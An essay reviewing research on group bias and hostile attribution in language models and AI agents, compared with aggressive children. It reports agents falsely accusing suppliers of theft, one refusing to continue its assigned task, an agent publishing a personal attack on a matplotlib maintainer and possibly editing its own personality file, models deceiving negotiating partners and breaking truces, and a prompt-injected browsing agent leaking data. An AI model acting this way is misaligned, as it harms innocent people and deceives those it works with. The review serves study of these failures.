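Fine-tuning seems to have the opposite effect on bias against other groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each as positive, neutral or negative. Fifty-six of the models, most of them only pretrained, needed only those two words as a prompt. Of these 56, all but four were more positive about "we" than about "they", and all but six were more negative about "they".

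The researchers also collected sentences with the same openings from the kind of web text developers use for pretraining and from real conversations between people and chatbots.

| Source of the sentences | Increase in the odds of a positive sentence for "we" | Increase in the odds of a negative sentence for "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 68% | 70% |
| The 56 models | 93% | 115% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
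| Users in real conversations | 86% | 158% |

The models' figure of 115% means that if 20% of sentences about "we" were negative, about 35% of sentences about "they" would be. Most of the 56 models were statistically indistinguishable from the web text on each measure, as we would expect if they had learned the bias from such text.

The measure is crude, though, because a negative sentence about "them" need not accuse anyone of meaning harm. Also, much of the web's praise for "us" presumably comes from companies and clubs advertising themselves, and one model similarly wrote that "we" were a group of talented young people.

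To get better evidence of cause, Hu and colleagues then trained several small models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for sentences about "we" than for sentences about "they". Afterward, the odds were 361% higher. The odds of a negative sentence were higher for "they", and that difference grew from 83% to 550%.

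For one of these models, GPT-2, the researchers also filtered the posts before training. Removing half of the positive sentences about "we" or the negative sentences about "they" made little difference. Removing all of both kinds left the model about as biased as before training on the posts, or less biased. Training text can therefore cause this bias, and filtering can prevent much of it, but the filtering has to be thorough.

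Post-training generally reduced the bias. Instruction-tuned models were less negative about "they" than their pretrained versions but favoured "we" about as much. Models trained on people's preferences between answers showed less of both biases. But these models received a different, longer prompt, which began with an unrelated sentence from the web. When a few models were tested with both kinds of prompt, one showed less bias with the longer prompt and another showed more, so the prompt may explain part of the difference.

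*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten Chinese models. The pretrained models were especially negative about "they", and instruction tuning often reduced the gap. It did less to reduce a gap in toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), so a model can become more positive about outsiders overall and still be ruder about them.

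### Credit and blame

Group bias can also affect how a model explains what somebody did. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) described people succeeding or failing at tasks such as a programming class, and asked three models whether the cause was effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The people's names indicated their gender and nationality, race or religion. If a model attributed outsiders' successes to luck and their failures to the outsiders themselves, it would be making something like Pettigrew's ultimate attribution error, although it isn't obvious which group a model would count as its own.

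The models treated groups differently, but not in a consistent direction. They credited or blamed Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women personally more often than men from the same groups. They often blamed Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures. Raj and colleagues' conclusion that marginalized groups get less credit and more blame seems too simple a summary of these results.

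All three models also blamed a person's effort or ability more when two people failed at the same task than when that person failed alone. The study can't show where any of these patterns came from, because it didn't include pretrained versions of the models.

### What each stage of training contributes

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after all of its later training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo 3, through each stage. They asked it for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly, and counted it as biased if it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They then put the same question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

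On 9.8% of the questions, the model had a bias after pretraining that survived this rewording, and on another 8.0% it had one that didn't. By the end of post-training, those figures were 12.6% and 38.9%. Pretraining had produced most of the stable biases, while post-training mainly added biases that depended on the wording. Raimondi and colleagues used a single wording, so we don't know which kind of bias their fine-tuned models had.

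The format of a question can also hide a bias in a pretrained model. Many models abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that the parts of the network that cause this already exist after pretraining, and that most pretrained models follow such hints in plain text. Training on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, none containing hints, made a pretrained model follow hints in a chat format too. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect in almost every comparison. But *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow hints. Differences in format might explain the disagreement.

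Post-training isn't fully independent of pretraining either. When developers train a model on people's preferences, they often use a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers. This second model is usually built from a pretrained one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built from Llama and Gemma, which initially favoured words associated with different values. Training on the same kind of preference data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

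On this evidence, negativity toward other groups is the bias that models most likely inherit from text, and post-training usually weakens it. Post-training strengthens the Knobe effect, whether or not the effect begins in the text. Complete reversals seem rarer. OLMo's negative score for belief bias is one possible case, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a finding that some intuitive errors of early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. The charitable view of whistleblowers could be another reversal if the training text reflects as much suspicion as human raters show, but nobody has shown that it does.

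Post-training might push judgments about intent and judgments about motive in opposite directions. The fine-tuned models readily answered that Bill caused harm on purpose, while the models in the whistleblower studies seldom described anyone as wanting to cause it. A coding agent with both tendencies would conclude that another agent had deleted its file deliberately but for a good reason. Researchers could test this with stories about ambiguous provocations, asking about intent and motive separately. They could also use Olmo 3 to see when each tendency appears, because its developers have released a version of the model from the end of every training stage.

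## AI agents that accused or punished others

Models were charitable about a whistleblower's motives when they read about him in a story, but some models running as agents have been much less charitable towards others when their own work went wrong. The earliest well-documented cases come from a simulated vending machine.

### A $2 fee and a missing delivery

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a small simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and ordered goods from suppliers by email. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a helper agent stocked the machine on request. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

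Most of the failures began the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had come and told the helper to stock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait a few hours and check again.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and also misread the rules, thinking it would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business. The announcement had no effect, and the simulation kept charging the fee. The agent complained of unauthorized charges, then wrote a simulated email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report "automated financial theft". It put the stolen funds at $24 and said that another $476 was under attack. These add up to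 its starting $500, so it seems to have counted every fee since the first day as stolen, including those charged before it announced the closure. When an automatic message reminded it to continue its mission, it refused, and it later listed attempts to make it continue as possible crimes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier, Adrian Everett, of taking its payment and sending nothing. He had sent the goods, but the agent drew its conclusion after checking its stock once, before they arrived. It emailed him every day, first giving him 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second. By then it was calling his response "deliberately evasive" and demanding $30,926.50, including $272.50 for the goods and $30,500 for the destruction of its business.

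### Where the factual error became an accusation

Both agents started from a false belief about what had happened. If Sonnet really had closed the business, the fee would have been a mistake, and asking about it would have been sensible. But Sonnet called the fee theft, which was a judgment about intent, when a billing system that had not registered the closure would have explained the charge equally well. Similarly, Haiku could reasonably have asked for a refund if its goods were missing, but it had no good reason to assume fraud rather than a late or lost parcel.

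Each agent made two errors, and correcting the first would have prevented the accusation. In this respect the agents did worse than Leo, because he was interpreting a real harm, the milk in his lap, while Everett had done no harm.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries without accusing anybody, at least in the runs Backlund and Petersson describe. An o3-mini agent looked for someone who could fix the problem and then forgot how to use its tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, wrongly thinking it had almost no money left. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but later noticed the date on an email, worked out that its goods had arrived, and started selling again. The same event can therefore lead one agent to blame a supplier and another to blame itself or nobody. With at most five runs per model, we can't tell whether the Claude models were more suspicious than the others or just had two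 bad runs that stood out.

Newer models manage the business far better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a competitive version of the test in which Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with a record average of $11,182. The article lists plenty of misconduct but no meltdowns or false accusations. Opus 5 invented rival bids in negotiations with suppliers, broke 11 truces with competing agents, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. A news article might not mention a rare false accusation, so this is only moderate evidence that newer models have stopped making them. It is better evidence that agents now have more reason to distrust each other, since a competitor that suspected Opus 5 of planning to break a truce would often have been right.

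### The rejected code

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent's account, MJ Rathbun, ran on the agent software OpenClaw. It had submitted a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh had closed the submission. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, and that the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

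The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026). In the blog post, it attributed motives to Shambaugh, claiming that the submission "threatened him", that he wanted to protect "his little fiefdom", and that the cause was "insecurity, plain and simple" (Cyber Magazine, 2026). The agent later posted an apology.

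Shambaugh closed the submission on purpose, so this wasn't an ambiguous provocation in the strict sense. It is closer to the stories in which a child says "no, you can't play", where only the reason is ambiguous, except that Shambaugh had given a reason. The agent was correct that he had rejected the code because of who wrote it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good policy. But it had no evidence that he felt threatened. It made up that discreditable motive and substituted it for the fairly ordinary one he had stated.

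Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its accusation rather than to his account or the full discussion.

### The operator and the personality file

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, according to a post by Shambaugh copied in the AI Incident Database (2026). He had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and he mostly sent it short messages such as "respond how you want". He said he had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, he told it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the attack.

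He also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Another instruction was "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you".

The line about bullying may have mattered most. It implies that the agent should expect bullying, though it doesn't tell the agent to attack anyone. An agent with that expectation could easily mistake a routine rejection for bullying. In Bayesian terms, the file may have raised the agent's prior for hostility. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said he didn't know when the instruction not to stand down had been added. If the agent added such lines itself, it helped create its own expectation of hostility.

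It is still uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The evidence for autonomy is that the submission, the attack and the apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any point in that stretch, and may have invented the personality file afterwards. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but pointed out that an operator could very easily prompt an agent to do it.

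If the operator told the agent to accuse Shambaugh of insecurity, the hostile attribution was the operator's, and the agent only wrote it up. Even if the agent acted alone, outsiders don't know which model was responsible, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

### Mistaking a reciprocator for an enemy

In a game, researchers can decide what the other player is like, which lets them check an agent's judgment against the truth. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a fairly small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The model was shown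 the last ten rounds and told that there was a 70% chance of another round.

It played 50 games against each of five opponents that followed fixed rules. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after every sentence and measured which opponent it thought it was facing and what it was about to do. These are the averages before and after it reasoned:

| Opponent's rule | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
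|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Choose at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperate until the model defects, then always defect | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Copy the model's last move (tit-for-tat) | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

With reasoning, the model played better against every opponent except tit-for-tat, which cooperates with anyone who cooperates. Cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat, but the model became much less likely to cooperate as it reasoned. In 95% of the rounds where it misidentified its opponent, it had considered the right answer earlier and abandoned it. In one such round, it briefly considered whether the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, then raised the possibility that the opponent was "trying to punish me" and "trying to exploit my behavior", and defected.

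The mistake became more common as a game went on. In the last ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the model assigned the correct rule an average probability of 43% and was 73% likely to defect. It increasingly misidentified its opponent as one that always defects, and retaliated against a player that was only copying its previous move.

Some of these mistakes were not errors of reasoning. If both players have defected for ten rounds, the record is the same whether the opponent always defects or plays tit-for-tat, so the model could not distinguish them from the record alone. But the model had helped to produce that record by defecting, much as a suspicious child can provoke the hostility he expects. It could also have tested which strategy the opponent was using by cooperating for two rounds. With these payoffs, it would lose about 1.7 points on average against an opponent that always defects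 and gain about 3.7 against tit-for-tat, so the test would be worthwhile if the model assigned tit-for-tat a probability of at least one in three.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for words related to exploitation in the model's internal activity. In the round just described, such words appeared there well before the model wrote any of them, so it may have been suspicious before it said so. But across all the games, these words were most common against opponents that the model could exploit, so they may often have reflected an opportunity to exploit rather than a fear of being exploited. The model did exploit opponents that always cooperated, defecting against them almost every time by the last ten rounds.

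*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how strategies written by AI models respond to accidental defections, which are somewhat like ambiguous provocations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in some matches 10% of all moves were flipped at random. When Claude's cooperative strategies played each other, they averaged 2.99 points per player per round without accidents and 2.07 with them. GPT-4o's average fell from 3.00 to 2.62. Two players who ignored every accident would still have averaged 2.89, so retaliation probably caused most of the loss. However, a strategy that always forgives is easy to exploit, so some retaliation may have been worth the lost points.

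### Agents that doubted each other at work

Games leave out most of the information agents would use to judge each other, such as excuses and promises. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which personal agents assigned tasks for their employees over chat. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told a friend privately that they wouldn't work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them. One of them had to work with him. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private, but another agent kept asking them for reasons.

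A language model then read the agents' reasoning and messages in 82 runs and looked for points where one agent came to doubt another's honesty. It counted 187 doubts in 60 of the runs. About half were firm conclusions and the rest were suspicions. The agents challenged the other party publicly in 62% of cases.

Some of the doubts rested on quite good evidence. For example, an agent would notice that a colleague had cited an easily moved meeting to refuse a task, and conclude that the meeting wasn't the real reason. Other doubts arose when an agent claimed that the manager had settled a matter the manager had reportedly refused to decide.

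The judge didn't check whether the doubts were correct, but many of them probably were. Under the same strict confidentiality instructions, about seven in ten of Alice's and Carol's agents made false or misleading statements. Of the 187 doubts, 134 concerned those two agents, which had a secret to protect. Another 50 concerned Dan's and Bob's agents, which had no such secret. False accusations may be more common among these 50, though an agent with no secret can still misreport what people agreed.

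An agent can also correctly conclude that someone is lying but misjudge the motive. In one run, Carol's agent decided that Alice's agent was attempting "sabotage-by-stalemate". Alice's agent may well have been stalling, but the researchers had given it a reason to stall that was unrelated to harming Carol. In another run, Alice's agent guessed that Carol might also be avoiding Bob, stopped pressing her to take the task, and offered to go to the manager together. Both agents suspected a hidden motive, but only the one that considered a sympathetic motive found a way to cooperate.

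### What agents do when told they are in danger

The agents in the company formed their own suspicions, but Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) planted the belief that others were dangerous. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, they divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two arbitrary groups. Over three simulated days, they repeatedly inserted statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into some agents' perceptions and memories. Other agents received statements that they felt no such threat.

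Agents that "felt" a threat to their safety or resources committed more hostile acts against the other group. Threats to values and traditions had about half as much effect, and added almost nothing when agents already "felt" physically threatened. Agents were less hostile in the hour after friendly contact with the other group. The researchers didn't control who met whom, so the contact may not have caused the drop in hostility.

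The experiment can't show whether agents over-perceive threats, because the researchers supplied the threat. An agent told that it feels threatened may act aggressively only because it is playing the role it was given. Abdurahman and colleagues also chose Mistral models because more heavily restricted models tend to suppress hostility. The study is still relevant to the matplotlib case, since it suggests that a sentence in an agent's instructions can be enough to make the agent treat others as enemies. A line such as "don't let anyone bully you" in a personality file is a milder version of what the agents in the experiment were told.

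### How common are false accusations?

The vending machine runs and the matplotlib incident prove that agents can make unfounded accusations, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Backlund and Petersson describe two such runs among roughly 40 in their main comparison. They picked striking examples, and both came from models that are long out of date. The matplotlib case became famous because it was unusual. Nobody has counted how many agents had code rejected that month and moved on, or how many concluded that a maintainer was prejudiced but didn't publish it.

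A developer would need about 3,000 consecutive tasks without a false accusation, including tasks where things go wrong, to show that an agent makes false accusations in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. A few successful months of running a vending machine provide far less evidence than that.

The controlled studies do have denominators, but their rates depend on the opponents and situations the researchers chose. Suppose an agent accuses 80% of the agents that deceive it and 5% of those that don't. In a company where 70% of the other agents are deceptive, about 97% of its accusations will be correct. In a company where only 1% are deceptive, about 14% of its accusations will be correct, even though its judgment is the same. The workplace simulation resembles the first company. Most real offices are presumably closer to the second, and researchers haven't yet measured how often agents in real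 offices accuse the innocent.

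## Where the human and AI cases match and where they differ

An agent that accuses an honest supplier of fraud behaves a lot like Leo when he shoves Owen over the milk. But similar behaviour can have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may have no effect on another. The table compares what researchers know about aggressive children with what they know about agents built on language models.

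| | Aggressive children | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the hostile reading | Unclear harm to the child, especially under threat | In known incidents, a failed task or a rejection; in experiments, a sentence that suggests a grudge or a threat |
| How stable it is | Some children are consistently more suspicious than others, though the differences are modest | It can change with the prompt, the persona or the record of past events |
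| What it costs | Fights and rejection by classmates | False accusations, sometimes public ones, and lost cooperation |
| What reinforces it | Other children hit back, and the child remembers it | Other agents retaliate, and the retaliation stays in the history that the model reads |
| What changes it | Lessons change children's answers, with small or uncertain effects on aggression | Prompts, edited histories and further training change moves in games, with unknown effects on judgments of intent |

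### Records of past conflict

The human and AI cases match most closely in how the behaviour reinforces itself. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven language models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents that saw more history cooperated less. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80. With a long history, a defection and the retaliation for it stay in view for dozens of rounds, much as Leo's fights stay in his memory.

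The content of the history mattered more than its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way.

The agents resemble Leo only partly. Words about trust and continued cooperation became rarer in their reasoning, but words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent as before. Those words should have become more common if the agents had been seeing more and more hostility. The agents may have given up on cooperating without concluding that anyone was malicious.

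Developers can also delete an agent's memories, which nobody can do for Leo. Deleting them could end a cycle of retaliation, but it would also destroy the evidence against an agent that really does attack others.

### How much a model changes with its situation

A child's suspicion is tied to anger and to years of personal history. Researchers haven't shown that anything comparable to anger drives an AI agent's accusations, so the relaxation that almost removed the bias in Dodge and Somberg's experiment has no obvious equivalent for AI.

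A model's behaviour towards others can also change a great deal with its situation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2 was restrained in scenarios without a deadline and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight games. The two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways, such as what the leaders stood to lose, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

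A model can behave differently even when the prompt stays the same. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) had the model Mixtral play many prisoner's dilemma games with little randomness in its output. Against opponents that never defected, it defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others.

Personas affect some models more than others. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four fairly small models 20 personas, including a man who retaliates if betrayed and a woman who still trusts people after clients cheated her. Two of the models shared the money in every round of most games, while the other two varied more.

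This instability makes a hostile bias easier to remove from an agent than from a child, but also easier to introduce. A careless operator can do so with a line in a personality file, as may have happened in the matplotlib case. It also makes test results less useful, because an agent that judges others fairly in one setting may not do so when it has a deadline or a longer memory.

### Copies that make the same mistake

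A teacher who asks three children what happened to the milk gets three partly independent opinions, but three copies of one model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake. Suppose a model accuses an innocent agent 5% of the time, and a developer acts only when three copies agree. All three would be wrong about one time in 8,000 if their errors were independent, but one time in 20 if they always made the same errors.

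Copies can also make each other more suspicious. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studied this with simple learning agents, not language models, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each intended move had a fixed chance of flipping. The agents knew this error rate and used Bayes' rule to infer their partner's intended move. If 10% of moves flip, an agent should think a single defection was probably an error only if it was more than 90% sure beforehand that its partner meant to cooperate.

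Against tit-for-tat, these agents did better than agents that took every move at face value, except at the highest error rate, where the two did about equally well. Against copies of themselves, they also did better than the face-value agents when 5% of moves flipped. At 15%, they did worse, and only about a quarter of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. When one agent mistook an error for hostility and retaliated, its copy correctly saw a deliberate attack and became less trusting. Tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule, so it can't lose trust this way. A population of identical agents may therefore need a rule for restoring trust, even if each agent reasons well about the evidence it has.

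Shared errors do have one advantage. A developer who corrects the model corrects every copy, whereas BrainPower has to teach each boy separately.

### Charity and real deception

Language models have so far tended to judge whistleblowers too kindly by human standards, and a similar tendency can do harm when an opponent exploits it. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly escalated further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this deliberate strategy to poor self-calibration and lost decisively. It mistook a hostile plan for incompetence, which is the reverse of Leo's mistake.

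Across all the games, GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini 3 Flash's tended to overestimate it. Claude's forecasts showed almost no bias in either direction on average. Making every model predict less aggression would therefore have made GPT-5.2's forecasts less accurate.

Models may also be too ready to believe what others tell them. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to assume statements are true, and that models judging honesty show this tendency more strongly.

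Agents have good reason to expect some deception. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models send a message to another player before choosing a move. None were told to deceive, but every model misrepresented its move in at least some conditions, and models that reasoned better tended to do so more. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models became deceptive when trained by reinforcement learning to get better deals.

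Even a real accident can help someone deceive others. In Payne's simulation, a player's nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating further than intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation. An agent that always accepted "it was an accident" would be easy to exploit in such a game.

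These findings suggest that it may be reasonable to expect hostility more often from competing AI agents than from children on a playground, though nobody has measured either rate well. Games that reward deception are also weak evidence about agents that work for the same company and share a goal.

With AI agents, it may also be unclear whose intention matters. When Todd throws a ball, only his intention is in question. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. The person who planted the instruction meant harm, but the agent's owner did not. In another example, a badly configured agent that checks prices overwhelms another company's service, and nobody meant any harm. In both cases, the victim should block the agent at once but would be wrong to accuse its owner of an attack. Agents therefore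 have even more reason than children to keep self-protection separate from blame.

### Have researchers tested the human remedies on models?

No published trial seems to have taught agents to consider benign explanations and then measured whether they accused or punished others less. Several related trials exist, but most measured what agents did without asking what they believed about anyone's intentions.

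Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a war game in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. When the model had to write its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score was 57% lower than with the ordinary prompt. Adding a note of about 50 words, which included a warning that adversaries might misinterpret the country's actions, lowered the score by only 8%.

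The larger reduction is a change in behaviour, but asking a model to think about de-escalation comes close to telling it to de-escalate. The short note was about how others might misread the model's own country, whereas BrainPower teaches boys that they might misread others. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure how well the countries achieved their other goals, so the calmer countries may have been easier to exploit.

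Asking a model to reason before it decides can make it less cooperative. In one of Liu and colleagues' games, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision, but 7% of the time when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning often listed past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify. Asking the model to list possible causes of an ambiguous act might work better, but this would need to be tested separately.

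**Further training.** Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from one game. When the model saw 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in four games, three of which were not in the training data. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have just learned to cooperate regardless of the situation. It also played only against copies of itself, where always cooperating carries no risk. Balanced training would have to include both real attacks and accidents, and reward the model for telling them apart.

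Chojnacki steered a model's internal activity towards good-faith negotiation, which lowered its average probability of defection by 28 percentage points. That average covered every possible three-round history, including those in which the opponent had defected every time, so the model hadn't necessarily become better at judging whom to trust.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that a model's words and actions can move in opposite directions. Steering Qwen 2.5-7B towards forgiveness made its answers more forgiving, as rated by another model, but made its choices less forgiving in several games. After a betrayal in a trust game, for example, it wrote about rebuilding confidence while sending the other player only about $30 of a possible $100. Wu and Shi measured only ratings when they steered Gemma, so the change they found may not carry over to behaviour.

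Sun and Zhang also found that a model's expectations of others are partly separate from how generous or forgiving it is. Developers might therefore be able to correct an agent's expectation of hostility without making it more forgiving of real attacks.

An agent that asks why its file is missing before retaliating learns something only if honest and hostile agents tend to give different answers. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. The researchers told pairs of identical models how a previous round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each apologise, and then had both choose their next move.

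After defecting against a cooperator, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in about 73% of trials when it apologised and 41% when it didn't, so its apologies were somewhat informative. Mistral Large 3's apologies could be misleading. After both sides had defected, Mistral cooperated about 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't. In all 30 trials where one copy of Mistral had exploited the other, both copies apologised and then defected.

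GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting against a cooperator, and then cooperated. Their victims cooperated in only 66% of those trials with GPT-5.5 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some refused to cooperate with a partner that was now cooperating. The experiment can't show whether apologies reduced retaliation, because the models chose whether to apologise and these two almost always did. Agents may do better to ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a log, than to rely on an apology.

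Training for children changed their answers more reliably than their behaviour. Several interventions on models changed behaviour, sometimes by a lot, but researchers didn't find out whether the models had become better at judging intent.

### A test with known answers

A better test would measure judgment and behaviour separately, in cases where researchers know the truth. The design below is one possible version, and all its numbers are invented.

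In each of 1,000 runs, a coding agent finds that another agent has deleted a file it needs. The researchers control the other agent, which is a saboteur in 200 runs and makes an honest mistake in 800. They tell the coding agent that 20% of deletions are sabotage and let it read a log. The log may show a routine clean-up of the wrong folder, have a gap around the time of the deletion, or show that the other agent searched for the file by name just before deleting it. Saboteurs sometimes fake a clean-up, and honest agents sometimes search by name, so no log proves whether the deletion was sabotage.

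| What the log shows | Runs with sabotage | Runs with a mistake | Correct probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine clean-up | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Gap | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Search for the file by name | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The coding agent estimates the probability of sabotage and then decides what to do. It can restore the file, ask for an explanation, restrict the other agent's access, or retaliate by deleting the other agent's work. Human programmers do the same task for comparison. The results might look like this:

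| | Correct | Programmers | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after a routine clean-up | 5% | 8% | 17% | 5% | 20% |
| Estimate after a gap | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a search by name | 80% | 85% | 94% | 80% | 20% |
| Share of innocent agents it retaliated against | 0% | 4% | Under 1% | 17% | 2% |

Agent A starts with a 50% prior and updates it correctly, so its only error is the prior. It rarely retaliates despite its suspicions. Agent B judges perfectly but retaliates in 30% of the runs with a gap and 90% of those with a search by name. This harms 138 of the 800 innocent agents. Agent C has the right prior but ignores the evidence.

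Most of the stories for children present only ambiguous cases. A similar test of the agents would include only the runs with a gap. Agent A would seem to be the problem and B and C would look perfect, even though B is the most dangerous of the three and C would miss most of the obvious sabotage. The developer should correct A's prior, limit what B can do without permission, and train C to use evidence.

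The researchers should also score how well each agent protects itself, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would seem harmless. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) is a useful model. In its simulation of New York City, it separately measures how often agents follow suggestions from hostile agents and how often they refuse honest help. The file test could similarly measure how often an agent leaves a saboteur's access unchanged and how often it restricts an innocent agent.

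A hundred programmers judging ten deletions each would show how much people differ, but a thousand runs of one model with one prompt are closer to a thousand answers from the same person. Researchers would have to repeat the test with other models, prompts, personas and lengths of memory before drawing conclusions about agents in general. They should also pair some agents with copies of themselves for many rounds, in case suspicion builds up as it did in Mahadew and Shock's simulations.

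The same design could test a remedy if the researchers told Agent A to consider innocent explanations in a random half of its runs. If the instruction corrected A's prior, A's average estimate would fall from 50% to about 20% after a gap, but only from 94% to about 80% after a search by name. If the estimate after a search by name also fell to 20%, the instruction would have made A discount strong evidence of sabotage.
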